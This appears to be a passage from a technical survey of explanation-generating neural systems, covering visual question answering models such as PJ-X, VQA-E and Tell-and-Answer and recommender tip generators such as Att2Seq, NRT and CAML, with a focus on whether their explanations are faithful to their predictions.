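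VQA-X also includes 6,800 complementary pairs, in which two similar photographs share a question but have different answers. For the question "Is this a zoo?", the trained network answers "no" for one picture because "the zebras are standing in a green field", and "yes" for the other because "there are animals in an enclosure". The pairs are meant to test whether a generator uses evidence from the photograph or repeats what it has memorised for that type of question. They are a weak test because the generator also receives the answer. A generator that ignored the photograph could write about a field after every "no" and an enclosure after every "yes", and its explanations would look right for this pair. Two photographs with the same question and the same answer make a better test, because any difference between the explanations must come from the photographs. In an example from the 2016 version,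 both pictures show baseball, and the generator writes that one player is "holding a bat" and the other is "swinging a bat".

### How PJ-X answers and explains

The network is called PJ-X, for Pointing and Justification Explanation. An existing image network divides the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell by a vector $v_{n,m}$ of 2,048 numbers. An LSTM turns the question into a vector $q$. The answering model multiplies the image and question features entry by entry, and further layers reduce the result to one score $s_{n,m}$ per cell. A softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

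$$\alpha^{ans}_{n,m} = \frac{\exp(s_{n,m})}{\sum_{i,j}\exp(s_{i,j})}$$

These weights form an attention map. If there were only three cells, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model adds up the cell vectors in these proportions, multiplies the sum by the question vector, and chooses among the 3,000 most frequent answers:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max\ \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_4\Big[\Big(\sum_{n,m}\alpha^{ans}_{n,m}\,v_{n,m}\Big)\odot q\Big] + b_4\Big)$$

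The explanation generator starts from the predicted answer $\hat{y}$, which it converts into a vector:

$$a = W_6\tanh(W_5\hat{y} + b_5) + b_6$$

It multiplies $a$ with the combined image and question features of every cell, computes new scores, and obtains a separate attention map, $\alpha^{exp}$. The conditioning vector for the sentence is

$$c = \Big(W_{10}\sum_{n,m}\alpha^{exp}_{n,m}\,v_{n,m} + b_{10}\Big)\odot(W_{11}q + b_{11})\odot a$$

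and an LSTM decoder writes the explanation from $c$, word by word. For activities, which have no question, a vector of ones takes the place of $q$.

The generator and the answering model share the image features and the encoded question. The formula for $c$ does not include the answering map $\alpha^{ans}$, so the generator receives information about how the answering model weighted the cells only through the answer. For VQA, Park and colleagues trained the answering model first and then either froze it or adjusted it further while training the generator. For activities, they trained both parts together.

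### What better sentences and attention contributed

Park and colleagues compared generated explanations with human ones on 1,000 test cases from each dataset, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each case, three judges saw the generated and the human sentence without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of cases in which at least two judges agreed that the generated sentence was at least as good as the human one. Every generator in the table received the correct answer.

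| Generator | VQA-X, CIDEr | VQA-X, as good as human | ACT-X, CIDEr | ACT-X, as good as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird model, trained on descriptions | – | – | 12.4 | 17.4% |
| PJ-X, trained on descriptions | 36.2 | 34.5% | 20.3 | 22.9% |
| PJ-X without the explaining map | 66.3 | 40.1% | 33.3 | 21.4% |
| PJ-X | 73.4 | 45.1% | 58.7 | 38.2% |

The reference sentences are all explanations, so CIDEr favours generators trained on explanations. The judges' verdicts deserve more weight, since Kayser and colleagues later found a correlation of only 0.40 between CIDEr and human ratings on VQA-X, and the other overlap metrics correlated about as weakly. The judges also preferred the full PJ-X to the version trained on descriptions. On ACT-X, however, training on explanations helped only in combination with the explaining map. Without the map, it led to slightly worse results than training on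 descriptions.

Earlier versions of the experiment gave different results. In 2016, Park and colleagues had only one explanation per training photograph for ACT-X, and judges favoured the generator trained on descriptions over the one trained on explanations, by 40.4% to 33.6%. There were three times as many descriptions as explanations, and descriptions often name the activity, which the writers of explanations had to avoid. The explaining map did not help on the smaller VQA-X used then (41.6% with it and 43.2% without). Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2017), in an extended abstract of *Attentive Explanations*, again found no benefit from the map on VQA-X. Both advantages in the final table therefore depend on the size and make-up of the datasets.

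In use, the generator has to explain the answering model's prediction, whether or not it is correct, and CIDEr falls from 73.4 to 71.3 on VQA-X and from 58.7 to 22.0 on ACT-X. The reference sentences justify the correct answer, so a sentence that justifies a wrong one shares few words with them. For example, when the system labelled a man painting a room as "vacuuming", it wrote that he was "pushing a vacuum cleaner". The fall is larger on ACT-X, probably because an activity label largely determines which objects the sentence mentions, whereas "yes" and "no" do not. The activity model may also be wrong more often.

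Park and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the explanation is consistent with the answering model. It shows that the sentence follows the label, much as the bird explanations did when the label was swapped, but the sentence and the label may still have different causes. In one example from the 2016 version, the system had to choose whether to stop or go at a red light, and it wrongly chose to go "because the light is green". Park and colleagues suggest that the model mistook the red light for a green one. That is possible, but a generator that has learned to associate "go" with green lights would write the same sentence even if the traffic light had not affected the answer.

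### Guessing whether the system was right

Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people judge if the system answered correctly. Participants saw a photograph, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether that answer was right. It was right in half of the cases.

| What participants saw | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
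| PJ-X, trained on descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| PJ-X without the explaining map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| PJ-X, sentence and map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The improvement is large, but the task was easier than it sounds because participants knew the correct answer. If they knew that the man was painting and the explanation mentioned a vacuum cleaner, they could work out that the system was wrong. The study therefore measures how well an explanation reveals the predicted answer, which a post-hoc sentence can do perfectly without any connection to the cause of the prediction. Ordinary users see the system's answer but not the correct one, so they can't detect errors this way.

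*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used a harder task. Participants had to predict whether a VQA model would answer correctly, or which answer it would give, without being told the correct answer. Attention maps, gradient-based maps and bars showing the model's confidence made no significant difference, but practice helped. After 50 examples with immediate feedback, participants predicted the model's exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had no feedback. They had learned patterns in its answers, such as "no" to "Is it raining?" almost regardless of the picture. The study did not test explanation sentences, so it does not contradict the PJ-X result, but it suggests that a good part of that result came from letting participants compare the explanation with the correct answer.

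### What the explaining map tells about the answer

PJ-X shows the user its explaining map as highlighted regions, which Park and colleagues describe as pointing to the evidence for the decision. To evaluate the maps, they asked annotators to outline the regions that most prominently justify the correct answer, then compared the network's maps with the human ones using two measures. Rank correlation compares the order of the 196 grid cells, from most to least important, in the two maps. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Earth mover's distance measures how far the weight in one map would have to move across the picture to match the other, so lower is better.

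| Map | Rank correlation, VQA-X | Rank correlation, ACT-X | Distance, VQA-X | Distance, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering map | 0.2211 | 0.0104 | 2.77 | 4.78 |
| Explaining map | 0.3423 | 0.3933 | 2.64 | 2.54 |
| Equal weight everywhere | 0.0003 | −0.0001 | 3.60 | 3.25 |

The explaining map matches the regions people marked better than the answering map does in all four comparisons. The advantage on VQA-X is not very stable, since the answering map was slightly closer by earth mover's distance in the 2017 abstract. The difference is large on ACT-X, where the map the network used to choose the activity has almost no correlation with the marked regions and is further from them by earth mover's distance than a map that gives every cell equal weight.

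Of the two maps, PJ-X uses only the answering map to compute the answer. It computes the explaining map afterwards, and learns to do so by imitating human sentences, so the explaining map shows which cells the sentence drew on. Suppose the network labels a picture "mountain biking" because of a helmet, but the generator, which is given the label, gives most weight to the mountain path. The user sees the path highlighted, reads that the man is riding down a mountain path, and concludes that the path led to the label. The sentence and the map agree, but both come from the generator, so their agreement is no evidence about the answering model. Even the answering map is limited evidence, because it shows where the features came from but not what information the model took from them.

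Park and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2017, writing that answering maps can help people understand and debug a model, while explaining maps agree better with human justifications. In the final paper, they call PJ-X's output a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", like one person's explanation of what another person did. By that description, human annotations are the right standard for the explaining map, and a good score means that the map is plausible.

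### VQA-E: explanations made from captions

Paying people to write explanations is expensive, but Li, Tao and colleagues, also in 2018, built the *VQA-E* dataset without new annotations and made it more than six times the size of VQA-X. They preferred text to attention maps partly because visually impaired people, who are likely to use VQA, can't see a map. These users also can't check a sentence against the picture, and *Believing without Seeing* (2025) warns that invented visual details can sway them.

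Each photograph in the VQA dataset already has five captions. For every question and answer, a program finds the most relevant caption by comparing word vectors. The similarity of question $Q$, with $T_q$ words, to caption $C$ is

$$S(Q,C) = \frac{1}{T_q}\sum_{w\in Q}\ \max_{w'\in C}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(w,w')\big)$$

so each word in the question counts as much as its best match in the caption. The program does the same for the answer and averages the two scores. It then turns question and answer into a statement and merges this with the caption. For the question "What is the man holding?", the answer "umbrella" and the caption "a man in a suit walks down a wet street", the result would be something like "a man in a suit holding an umbrella walks down a wet street". Explanations with a similarity below 0.6 are discarded. This left 269,786 explanations, for 41% of all question-answer pairs.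 The method worked for 90% of questions that start with "what sport is", but for only 4% of those that start with "do you", since captions rarely contain evidence for a matter of opinion.

People rated these explanations 4.23 out of 5 for relevance, meaning how well they could infer the answer from the sentence, and rated the unmodified captions 2.72. Much of this difference is unsurprising, because the merging step writes the answer into the sentence. Kayser and colleagues, who left VQA-E out of their benchmark, cite a later study in which people found that only 66.5% of the dataset's explanations supported the answer.

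The VQA-E network is a multi-task model that weights its two losses equally. It computes one attention map from the question, combines the attended image features with the question in a joint vector $h$, and passes $h$ to both the answer classifier and an LSTM that generates the explanation. Unlike PJ-X, it uses the same map for both tasks and doesn't give the LSTM the answer. The map is therefore used to compute the answer, but the classifier and the LSTM can still use different parts of $h$.

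Learning to explain improved the answers. Li and colleagues compared what the network learned to write alongside its answers, using the same image features each time:

| Sentences in training | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.78% |
| Random caption of the same photograph | 58.74% |
| Most relevant caption | 62.18% |
| Explanation | 63.51% |

They argue that a network can often guess an answer from the question alone, and that having to write an explanation forces it to use the image. The random captions lowered accuracy, so practice in describing images does not fully account for the gain. But the explanations also contain the answer, so the network sees the correct answer a second time during training, which may explain part of the improvement over relevant captions. When Kayser and colleagues tested joint training on other systems and datasets, it mostly left accuracy unchanged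 or raised it slightly, but in one case it raised accuracy a lot.

Higher accuracy is also poor evidence that a network relies on the right parts of a picture. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examines methods that train networks to rely on the image regions people consider important. These methods raised accuracy on one benchmark even when the regions were instead chosen at random and changed in every round of training.

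### Tell-and-Answer: text before the answer

*Tell-and-Answer* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2018) generates text before the answer, whereas PJ-X generates its sentence after the answer and VQA-E generates the two together. One network estimates the probability that each of 256 common words applies to the photograph, and another writes a caption. A reasoning module then computes the answer from the word probabilities, the caption and the question, without access to the image features. An error in the caption can therefore cause a wrong answer.

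Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a photograph with the question "what sport are they playing?" The caption described "a group of people playing frisbee in a field", and the system answered "frisbee". When they changed "frisbee" to "soccer" in the caption, the system answered "soccer". With an empty caption, it answered "tennis", the most common answer to this question. This is a single example, but PJ-X lacks this kind of evidence because editing its explanations could never change its answers. On the validation set, a version that used only captions and questions was right 54.85% of the time with generated captions, 56.05% with the most relevant human caption and 46.21% with none.

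The last figure also shows how much the system can do without the text. To the question "Is there a ferry in the picture?", it answered "yes" with 99% confidence when the caption mentioned two ferries, and with the same confidence when the caption described a fire hydrant. Most "is there" questions in the training data have the answer "yes". Li and colleagues therefore classed an answer as guessed if the text shared too few words with the question. By this measure, the system had guessed nearly 30% of its 66,844 correct answers and 80% of its 54,668 wrong ones. The measure is rough, because a caption can be relevant to an answer without repeating words from the question. Still, a reader can use the text to spot doubtful answers, which is difficult with a post-hoc sentence written to fit the answer.

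The full system was slightly less accurate, at 59.93%, than a strong system that used image features but no attention, at 60.80%. However, the texts are incomplete explanations. The captioner doesn't receive the question, so it describes the scene, and the reader has to work out which part of the description led to the answer. The reasoning module also receives all 256 word probabilities, while a user would see only a short list of likely words. Text that comes before the answer can influence it, but a reader can't tell from the order alone which words did.

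### Training on the regions behind the answer

In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) objected that PJ-X's human-style sentences did not reflect how the system reached its answers. They kept this style of explanation but wanted the sentences to mention the objects that had influenced the answer.

Wu and Mooney first trained and then froze a VQA model that divides a photograph into at most 80 objects and gives each an attention weight. Their explanation generator receives the object features after the VQA model has weighted them, which PJ-X's generator does not. As with Barratt's bird explainer, the generator does not have to use this information.

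The training therefore includes a comparison. Grad-CAM, an existing method, uses gradients to estimate how much each object contributed to an output. Wu and Mooney apply it once to the score $s_{pred}$ of the predicted answer and once to the log-probability that the generator gives to a human explanation $y$. This yields two lists with one number per object. With $g$ for Grad-CAM and $v$ for the weighted object features, the faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

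$$S_f(y) = \cos\big(g(s_{pred}, v),\ g(\log p(y), v)\big)$$

Suppose a photograph contains a surfer, a board and a wave, and their contributions to the answer "surfing" are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. A human explanation about a man on a surfboard, with contributions of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, scores 0.98. An explanation about big waves, with contributions of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, scores 0.20. The generator is not trained on explanations that score below 0.3, such as the one about waves. Training also skips questions that the model answers wrongly, because VQA-X has no explanations for wrong answers. About 15,000 of the 29,000 training explanations remain.

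For the remaining explanations, training also minimises $1 - S_f$, alongside the usual next-word prediction loss and a smaller term that teaches the generator when a word should depend on the image. An ordinary multi-task loss has no term like $1 - S_f$, which compares the basis of the sentence with the basis of the answer.

At the end of training, about 30% of the human explanations could not be traced to the objects behind the model's answer. Wu and Mooney note that either these explanations give reasons the model did not use, or the generator failed to connect the words with the right objects.

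They tested the result using the same score $S_f$ on new photographs and a separate measure based on LIME. LIME blanks out random sets of objects 256 times and fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each object matters to the answer. The measure checks whether the influential objects resemble those the system links to words in its explanation. All three versions below learned from about 15,000 explanations. The LIME column uses the two most influential objects.

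| Training explanations | CIDEr | Average $S_f$ | LIME measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 83.4 | 0.38 | 0.601 |
| Filtered by $S_f$ | 85.1 | 0.45 | 0.651 |
| Filtered, with the $1 - S_f$ loss | 86.7 | 0.56 | 0.705 |

Both measures improve at each step, and the explanations remain as similar to human ones. When Wu and Mooney trained on all 29,000 explanations without the filter, CIDEr was even higher, at 88.8, but the filtered version scored better on three of the five overlap metrics.

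The gain in $S_f$ is the less surprising of the two, because the training optimised that score directly. The LIME measure is more independent, but it never penalises an explanation for mentioning an object that had no influence. For each influential object, it looks for the most similar object mentioned in the explanation, so an explanation that listed everything in the picture would get full marks. Wu and Mooney's explanations benefit little from this, because they link only 1.6 words to objects on average. Both tests cover only questions that the system answered correctly.

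Ambsdorf (2023), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, points out that the Grad-CAM score covers only the image, not the question. A VQA system may answer "no" to "Is it raining?" from the wording alone. The two lists could then agree on which objects mattered most, even if none of them had much effect on the answer.

Ambsdorf also reports that Kayser and colleagues could not reproduce the improvements in answers and explanations that Wu and Mooney had found. When Kayser and colleagues compared the systems on VQA-X, people rated how well the explanations justified the answer. Wu and Mooney's system scored 63.2 out of 100, PJ-X scored 65.4 and human explanations scored 84.5. Both systems used the same image features here, so Wu and Mooney's earlier lead over PJ-X may have come partly from dividing the image into objects more precisely. The ratings do not show which system's explanations are more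 faithful.

Even if the objects matched perfectly, this would test only part of the explanation. For "the man is riding a wave on a surfboard", the method can check whether the man and the surfboard influenced the answer, but not whether the riding did, since the model might have responded to his wetsuit. To test the stated reason, researchers have to change it in the picture and ask the question again. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) did this with current vision-language models in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, and the new answers and explanations were often inconsistent with the edited image.

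## 2017–2019: Recommenders that predict a rating and write its explanation

To get reference sentences for VQA-X, Park and colleagues had people write down why an answer was correct. Online shops already had similar text in millions of customer reviews, which described what people liked or disliked and came with star ratings. In 2017, researchers began to train explanation generators on these reviews. If a network can predict what a customer would write about a product, a recommender can show the predicted text as its explanation.

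Costa, Ouyang and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Generation of Natural Language Explanations*, argued that shoppers trust the opinions of other users, and that reviews, unlike templates, describe personal experience in natural language. A review is also closer to a reason than a caption is, because the reviewer chose the rating. But customers write reviews to explain their own opinions of products they have used, whereas a recommender has to explain a prediction about a product the customer may never have tried. No reviewer describes why a recommender predicted a rating, so a network that imitates reviews can learn to write justifications but not introspective explanations.

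### Reviews generated from ratings

Costa and colleagues used BeerAdvocate, a site where users review beers and rate their appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. They trained an LSTM on 4,000 reviews from each of five styles, ranging from amber ale to Russian imperial stout. The LSTM writes one character at a time, so it has to learn spelling and punctuation, but it can also produce words that are not in the training data. Its input at each step is

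$$x'_t = [\mathrm{onehot}(x_t);\ r]$$

The first part is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the latest character. The second part, $r$, holds the five ratings that came with the review, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The network receives these ratings with every character, so it doesn't have to keep them in memory through a long review.

The system does not predict ratings. To write about a beer for a particular user, Costa and colleagues mix two averages for each of the five aspects:

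$$r = \alpha\,\bar{r}_{user} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{r}_{beer}$$

If a user gives beers an average of 0.8 for taste, and this beer's average taste rating is 0.5, then weighting the two averages equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives a taste rating of 0.65. In the paper's example, using only the user's averages ($\alpha = 1$) produced a review with the line "i would drink this all night long", while using only the beer's averages ($\alpha = 0$) produced one that ends with "i wouldn't recommend it".

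Both reviews begin with a beer that "pours a clear amber color with a small white head". The network's only information about the beer is five averages, none of which gives its colour, so a black stout with the same averages would produce the same input. Costa and colleagues evaluated only readability, using eight formulas based on features such as the length of words and sentences. After 20 passes through the training data, ten generated reviews were as readable as ten real ones by these measures. The formulas can't detect false statements, so replacing "sweet" with "stale" would not change any of the eight scores.

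Dong, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generate Product Reviews from Attributes*, also gave the generator the identity of the user and the product. Their system, Att2Seq, learns a vector $g$ of 64 numbers for each user, each product and each of five rating levels. It joins the three vectors and computes

$$a = \tanh(H\,[g_{user};\ g_{product};\ g_{rating}] + b)$$

where $H$ and $b$ are learned. The result sets the initial state of a two-layer LSTM, which writes the review word by word. A second version adds an attention layer that weights the three vectors anew before each word. In one generated review, the rating had a high weight for "n't like" and the product had a high weight for "characters".

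The training data came from Amazon's book reviews. Dong and colleagues left out reviews of more than 60 words, because these mostly describe the plot, and kept 937,033 reviews of 80,256 books by 19,675 users. As baselines, they picked existing reviews at random from the training data, with or without conditions:

| Text compared with the customer's real review | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Any review | 0.86 |
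| A review of the same book with the same rating | 1.53 |
| A review by the same user with the same rating | 3.61 |
| Att2Seq | 4.51 |
| Att2Seq with attention | 5.03 |

The same customer's review of a different book scores more than twice as high as another customer's review of the right book. On this dataset, overlap apparently depends more on how a customer writes than on what the book is like. A generator can therefore gain much of its score by imitating the customer's writing habits, although shoppers read explanations to learn about the book.

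The rating strongly affects the text. For one user and one book, Att2Seq wrote of "a very boring book" when the rating was 1, "a nice story" when it was 3 and "a very good book" when it was 5. Two graduate students judged whether generated reviews were positive or negative, and for the version with attention, their judgments matched the input rating in 93% of cases. The bird explainer behaved similarly when Hendricks and colleagues swapped its labels. Att2Seq takes the rating as an input, so a recommender that used it would get praise for any book it rated highly, whatever the rating was based on.

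### NRT: a rating and a tip from the same factors

Li and colleagues trained one network, called NRT (neural rating and tips generation), to predict the rating and write the text. It generated the tip about "a great product for a great price". Tips are comments of about ten words that Yelp had introduced in its mobile app, such as "The risotto was excellent. Amazing service." According to *Persona-Aware Tips Generation* (2019), NRT was the first system to use tips for both tasks. The Amazon data has no tips, so Li and colleagues used the short summary at the top of each review. For Yelp reviews without a tip, they used the first sentence of the review.

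When NRT makes a prediction, it receives only a user and an item. It looks up their latent factors $u$ and $v$, which have 300 numbers each, and passes them to a rating network, a review-word model and a decoder.

Unlike the classic inner product, which pairs each user factor with a single item factor, NRT's rating network mixes all the factors in hidden layers:

$$h^r_1 = \sigma(W_1 u + W_2 v + b_1), \qquad h^r_l = \sigma(W^r_l h^r_{l-1} + b^r_l), \qquad \hat{r} = w^{T}h^r_L + b$$

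Li and colleagues used four layers. The rating loss is half the average squared error over the training set $X$:

$$L_r = \frac{1}{2|X|}\sum_{(u,i)\in X}(\hat{r}_{u,i} - r_{u,i})^2$$

The review-word model exists because a customer's full review contains more information than a tip, but is not available when the system predicts. NRT therefore learns to predict which words the review will contain. A hidden layer turns $u$ and $v$ into a vector $h^c$, and a softmax turns $h^c$ into a probability $\hat{c}_k$ for every word $k$ in the vocabulary. If $c_k$ is the number of times word $k$ occurs in the real review, the loss is

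$$L_c = -\sum_k c_k \log \hat{c}_k$$

Suppose the model predicts probabilities of 0.10 for "great", 0.05 for "sound" and 0.02 for "price". The loss for the review "great sound great price" is then 2 × 2.30 + 3.00 + 3.91 = 11.5. The model ignores word order. It is meant to make the latent factors and $h^c$ carry information about what this customer is likely to mention.

The decoder is a GRU, which starts from the state

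$$h_0 = \tanh(W_u u + W_v v + W_r\,e(\hat{r}) + W_c h^c + b_0)$$

where $e(\hat{r})$ is a one-hot vector for the predicted rating. From there it writes the tip word by word, and its loss $L_s$ is the usual negative log-likelihood of the customer's real tip. Training minimises everything together:

$$\lambda_r L_r + \lambda_c L_c + \lambda_s L_s + \lambda_n\left(\lVert U\rVert^2 + \lVert V\rVert^2 + \lVert\Theta\rVert^2\right)$$

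Here $U$ and $V$ contain the factors of all users and items, and $\Theta$ contains the other parameters. The last term discourages large values. Li and colleagues set the first three weights to 1 and $\lambda_n$ to 0.0001.

If the two tasks have equal weights, the texts will affect the shared factors much more than the ratings do, unless the program also averages the text losses over words. An RMSE of 0.93 corresponds to a rating loss of 0.43, whereas a ten-word tip whose words each have a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 30.

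### How a rating of 4.321 enters the sentence

Li and colleagues illustrate the conversion of the rating with a prediction of 4.321. NRT casts this number to the integer 4. Ratings can range from 0 to 5, so the one-hot vector has six places, and the fifth stands for 4:

$$4.321 \;\rightarrow\; 4 \;\rightarrow\; e(\hat{r}) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)^{T}$$

Multiplying $W_r$ by this vector picks out the fifth column of the matrix. The effect is easiest to follow in a toy decoder whose hidden state has two numbers instead of 400. Let the column for a rating of 4 be (0.9, 0.1), and let the other terms inside the tanh add up to (0.3, −0.2). The decoder then starts from

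$$h_0 = \tanh(1.2,\ -0.1) = (0.83,\ -0.10)$$

If the predicted rating had been 2.25, the decoder would have received the column for 2. If that column were (−0.8, 0.5) and everything else stayed the same, the decoder would start from tanh(−0.5, 0.3) = (−0.46, 0.29).

In this example, the output layer scores only two words. The score for "great" is twice the first number in the state, and the score for "poor" is minus twice that number. After a rating of 4, the scores are 1.67 and −1.67, and the softmax gives "great" a probability of 97%. After a rating of 2, that probability is 14%. The real decoder works the same way with a much larger vocabulary.

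This step casts the rating to an integer, which normally drops the decimals, so ratings of 4.07 and 4.87 would both reach the decoder as 4. Li and colleagues show the tip "Why do people hate this film." for the lower rating and "One of my favorite movies." for the higher. If the program does drop the decimals, the difference between these tips must come from the latent factors and $h^c$, not the rating vector.

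The rating vector is meant to control the sentiment of the tip, and in most of the published examples the predicted rating and the tip agree. A predicted rating of 1.46 came with "What a waste of time and money." and one of 2.25 with "Not as good as i expected." In the second case, the customer had given five stars with the comment "Jack of all trades master of none." Li and colleagues guess that the customer chose five stars by mistake. They also list a failure, in which a predicted rating of 4.34 came with the lukewarm tip "Not bad for the price." Li and colleagues selected these examples and do not report how often the rating and the tip agree.

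Some tips describe events that never happened. NRT generated "I have been using these for a couple of months." along with a predicted rating of 4.69. Li and colleagues wanted the tips to read as if the user had already bought the product. But as an explanation for a recommendation, the sentence is false for anyone who hasn't bought the product, and it gives them no reason to buy it.

### How much NRT improved on earlier systems

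Li and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset, tuned on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%. The table compares NRT with the best of the other systems they tested on each dataset. Lower RMSE and higher ROUGE-1 are better. ROUGE-1 is given as F1, which combines the share of generated words found in the customer's tip with the share of the tip's words found in the generated text.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Reviews | RMSE, best other | RMSE, NRT | ROUGE-1, best other | ROUGE-1, NRT |
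|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 603,668 | 367,982 | 8,887,781 | 0.933 | 0.927 | 12.62 | 12.67 |
| Electronics | 192,403 | 63,001 | 1,684,779 | 1.123 | 1.107 | 12.38 | 13.95 |
| Movies & TV | 123,960 | 50,052 | 1,697,533 | 1.005 | 0.985 | 12.37 | 16.20 |
| Yelp | 684,295 | 85,533 | 2,346,227 | 1.286 | 1.277 | 11.04 | 11.64 |

Rating errors fall by 0.6% on Books, 0.7% on Yelp, 1.4% on Electronics and 2.0% on Movies & TV. These differences are statistically significant, but with hundreds of thousands of test ratings even a tiny difference can be significant. A shopper would not notice a typical error shrinking from 1.286 stars to 1.277.

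The overlap scores vary more. On Movies & TV, NRT scores almost a third higher than the best alternative, but on Books it leads by only 0.05 points. The other systems selected a sentence from existing reviews rather than writing one, and LexRank had the advantage of using the customer's true rating to narrow the choice. NRT's tips are shorter than the selected sentences, so it has higher precision and mostly lower recall. On Books, 19% of the words it writes also appear in the customer's tip, and they account for 10% of the words in that tip.

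Li and colleagues attribute NRT's more accurate ratings to training it jointly to predict ratings and write tips. Their experiments don't establish this, because the other systems also differ from NRT in how they compute ratings and use reviews. The paper doesn't include the obvious test, which is to train NRT without the tips decoder and compare the rating errors.

### What shared factors guarantee

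NRT computes the rating first. The decoder then writes the tip from $u$, $v$, $h^c$ and the rating, which it receives only as a whole number. Nothing passes from the tip back to the rating, so deleting the trained decoder would not change any predicted rating. By the definition used for the bird explainer, NRT's tips are therefore post-hoc explanations, even though the network learned both tasks together.

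The tips do affect the ratings during training, because learning to write them changes $u$ and $v$, which the rating network takes as input. Learning to write tips does not directly change the rating network's own weights. Converting a rating of 4.321 to an integer gives 4, and still gives 4 if the rating changes slightly, so no gradient can pass back through the conversion. Once training is over, the tips' influence is fixed. It is the combined effect of millions of tips, so it does not show whether the words in a particular tip give the cause of a particular rating.

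Shared factors guarantee that both outputs are computed from the same 600 numbers. If two products had identical factors, any given user would get the same predicted rating and the same tip for both. But the rating network and the decoder can rely on different numbers among the 600. For example, headphones might have two item factors, the first reflecting value for money and the second reflecting sound. If the rating network computes 3 + 0.8 × the first factor, and the decoder writes "the sound is excellent" whenever the second factor is positive, headphones with factors (1.6, 0.9) get a rating of 4.28 and the sentence about sound. With factors (1.6, −0.9), they would get the same rating but not the sentence, because the sound factor doesn't affect the rating.

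Joint training can create a factor that affects the written tip but not the predicted rating. If customers often write about sound, storing information about it lowers the loss on the tips, even if that information doesn't improve the predicted ratings. The rating network can learn to give the factor no weight.

Li and colleagues describe a rating and a tip as two facets of one assessment, the first quantitative and the second qualitative. For example, a guest who enjoyed the risotto gives five stars and praises the risotto in the tip. Factors trained to predict both are more likely to represent what the guest cares about than factors trained to predict only the stars. Text also helps where ratings are scarce, because a sentence contains more information than a star rating. The Yelp data has only 3.4 reviews per user on average, and the network has to learn 300 factors for each user.

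This is a good argument for expecting better ratings and more suitable sentences. It doesn't show that the sentences are faithful, because it concerns what caused the customer's rating, not the network's prediction. *J3R*, which also learns vectors shared between rating prediction and review summaries, presents both the summaries and the vectors as explanations. The predicted rating does depend on the vectors, but nobody can read them without further analysis.

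### Adversarial training for more natural text

Lu, Dong and Smyth used a different training method for the text. *Why I like it* (2018) predicts ratings by matrix factorisation, the inner-product method, and generates explanations by adversarial sequence-to-sequence learning. A sequence-to-sequence network reads one sequence of words and writes another. In ordinary training it always continues from the correct previous words, but in use it continues from its own, so one odd word can lead to a situation that never occurred in training.

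Adversarial training deals with this by having the generator write whole texts during training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these texts from human ones, while the generator learns to fool it. In the standard form, $D(y)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to text $y$ being human, and the two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim human}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}[\log(1 - D(y))]$$

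If the discriminator gives a real review 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the quantity is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.2) = −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator does no better than chance and gives both reviews 0.5, the quantity falls to −1.39.

Lu, Dong and Smyth report that their system predicts ratings more accurately than the best existing systems, and they describe its explanations as effective and personalised. The discriminator resembles the sentence classifier that rewarded the bird explainer, but that classifier rewarded details that identified the species. The discriminator rewards text only for sounding human, so it can reward "The battery lasts all day" even if the claim is false or had nothing to do with the rating.

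### CAML: choosing concepts for both tasks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Co-Attentive Multi-Task Learning for Explainable Recommendation* that explanations generated from shared user and item vectors are vague. The vectors have no readable meaning, so they do not explicitly constrain what the sentence says, and they contain too little about how a particular user's tastes relate to a particular item. For a user who often wrote about humour, NRT explained a series with "I love this series," while their own system, CAML, wrote "If you like british humor, you will love this series."

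CAML reads earlier reviews by the user and earlier reviews of the item, and leaves out the review that it has to predict. It represents each review by the sum of its word vectors, and scores every pair of a user review $d_{u,i}$ and an item review $d_{v,j}$:

$$\varphi_{i,j} = F(d_{u,i})^{T}\,W_d\,F(d_{v,j})$$

where $F$ is a small network and $W_d$ a learned matrix. Each review then keeps its highest score. For example, a user has reviewed a comedy and a war film, and a series has one review about its British humour and another about its DVD box. The scores might be:

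| | Review of the humour | Review of the DVD box |
|---|---|---|
| User's comedy review | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| User's war film review | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The user's reviews keep scores of 2.0 and 0.4, and the item's reviews keep 2.0 and 0.3. CAML adds random noise to these scores and selects the review with the highest result on each side. With the type of noise it uses, it has an 83% chance of picking the comedy review and an 85% chance of picking the humour review. Selecting a single review gives no useful gradient, so in training CAML computes gradients as if it had taken a weighted mixture of the reviews.

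It then repeats the procedure inside the two selected reviews to choose concepts, which are words for features such as "comedy" or "song". Chen and colleagues took these words from a large knowledge graph and narrowed them to between 652 and 1,004 per dataset. Several runs with different noise yield several reviews and concepts. CAML combines their vectors with ordinary latent factors and passes the result to both the rating predictor and a GRU decoder. As in NRT, the decoder also receives the predicted rating as a whole number in a one-hot vector.

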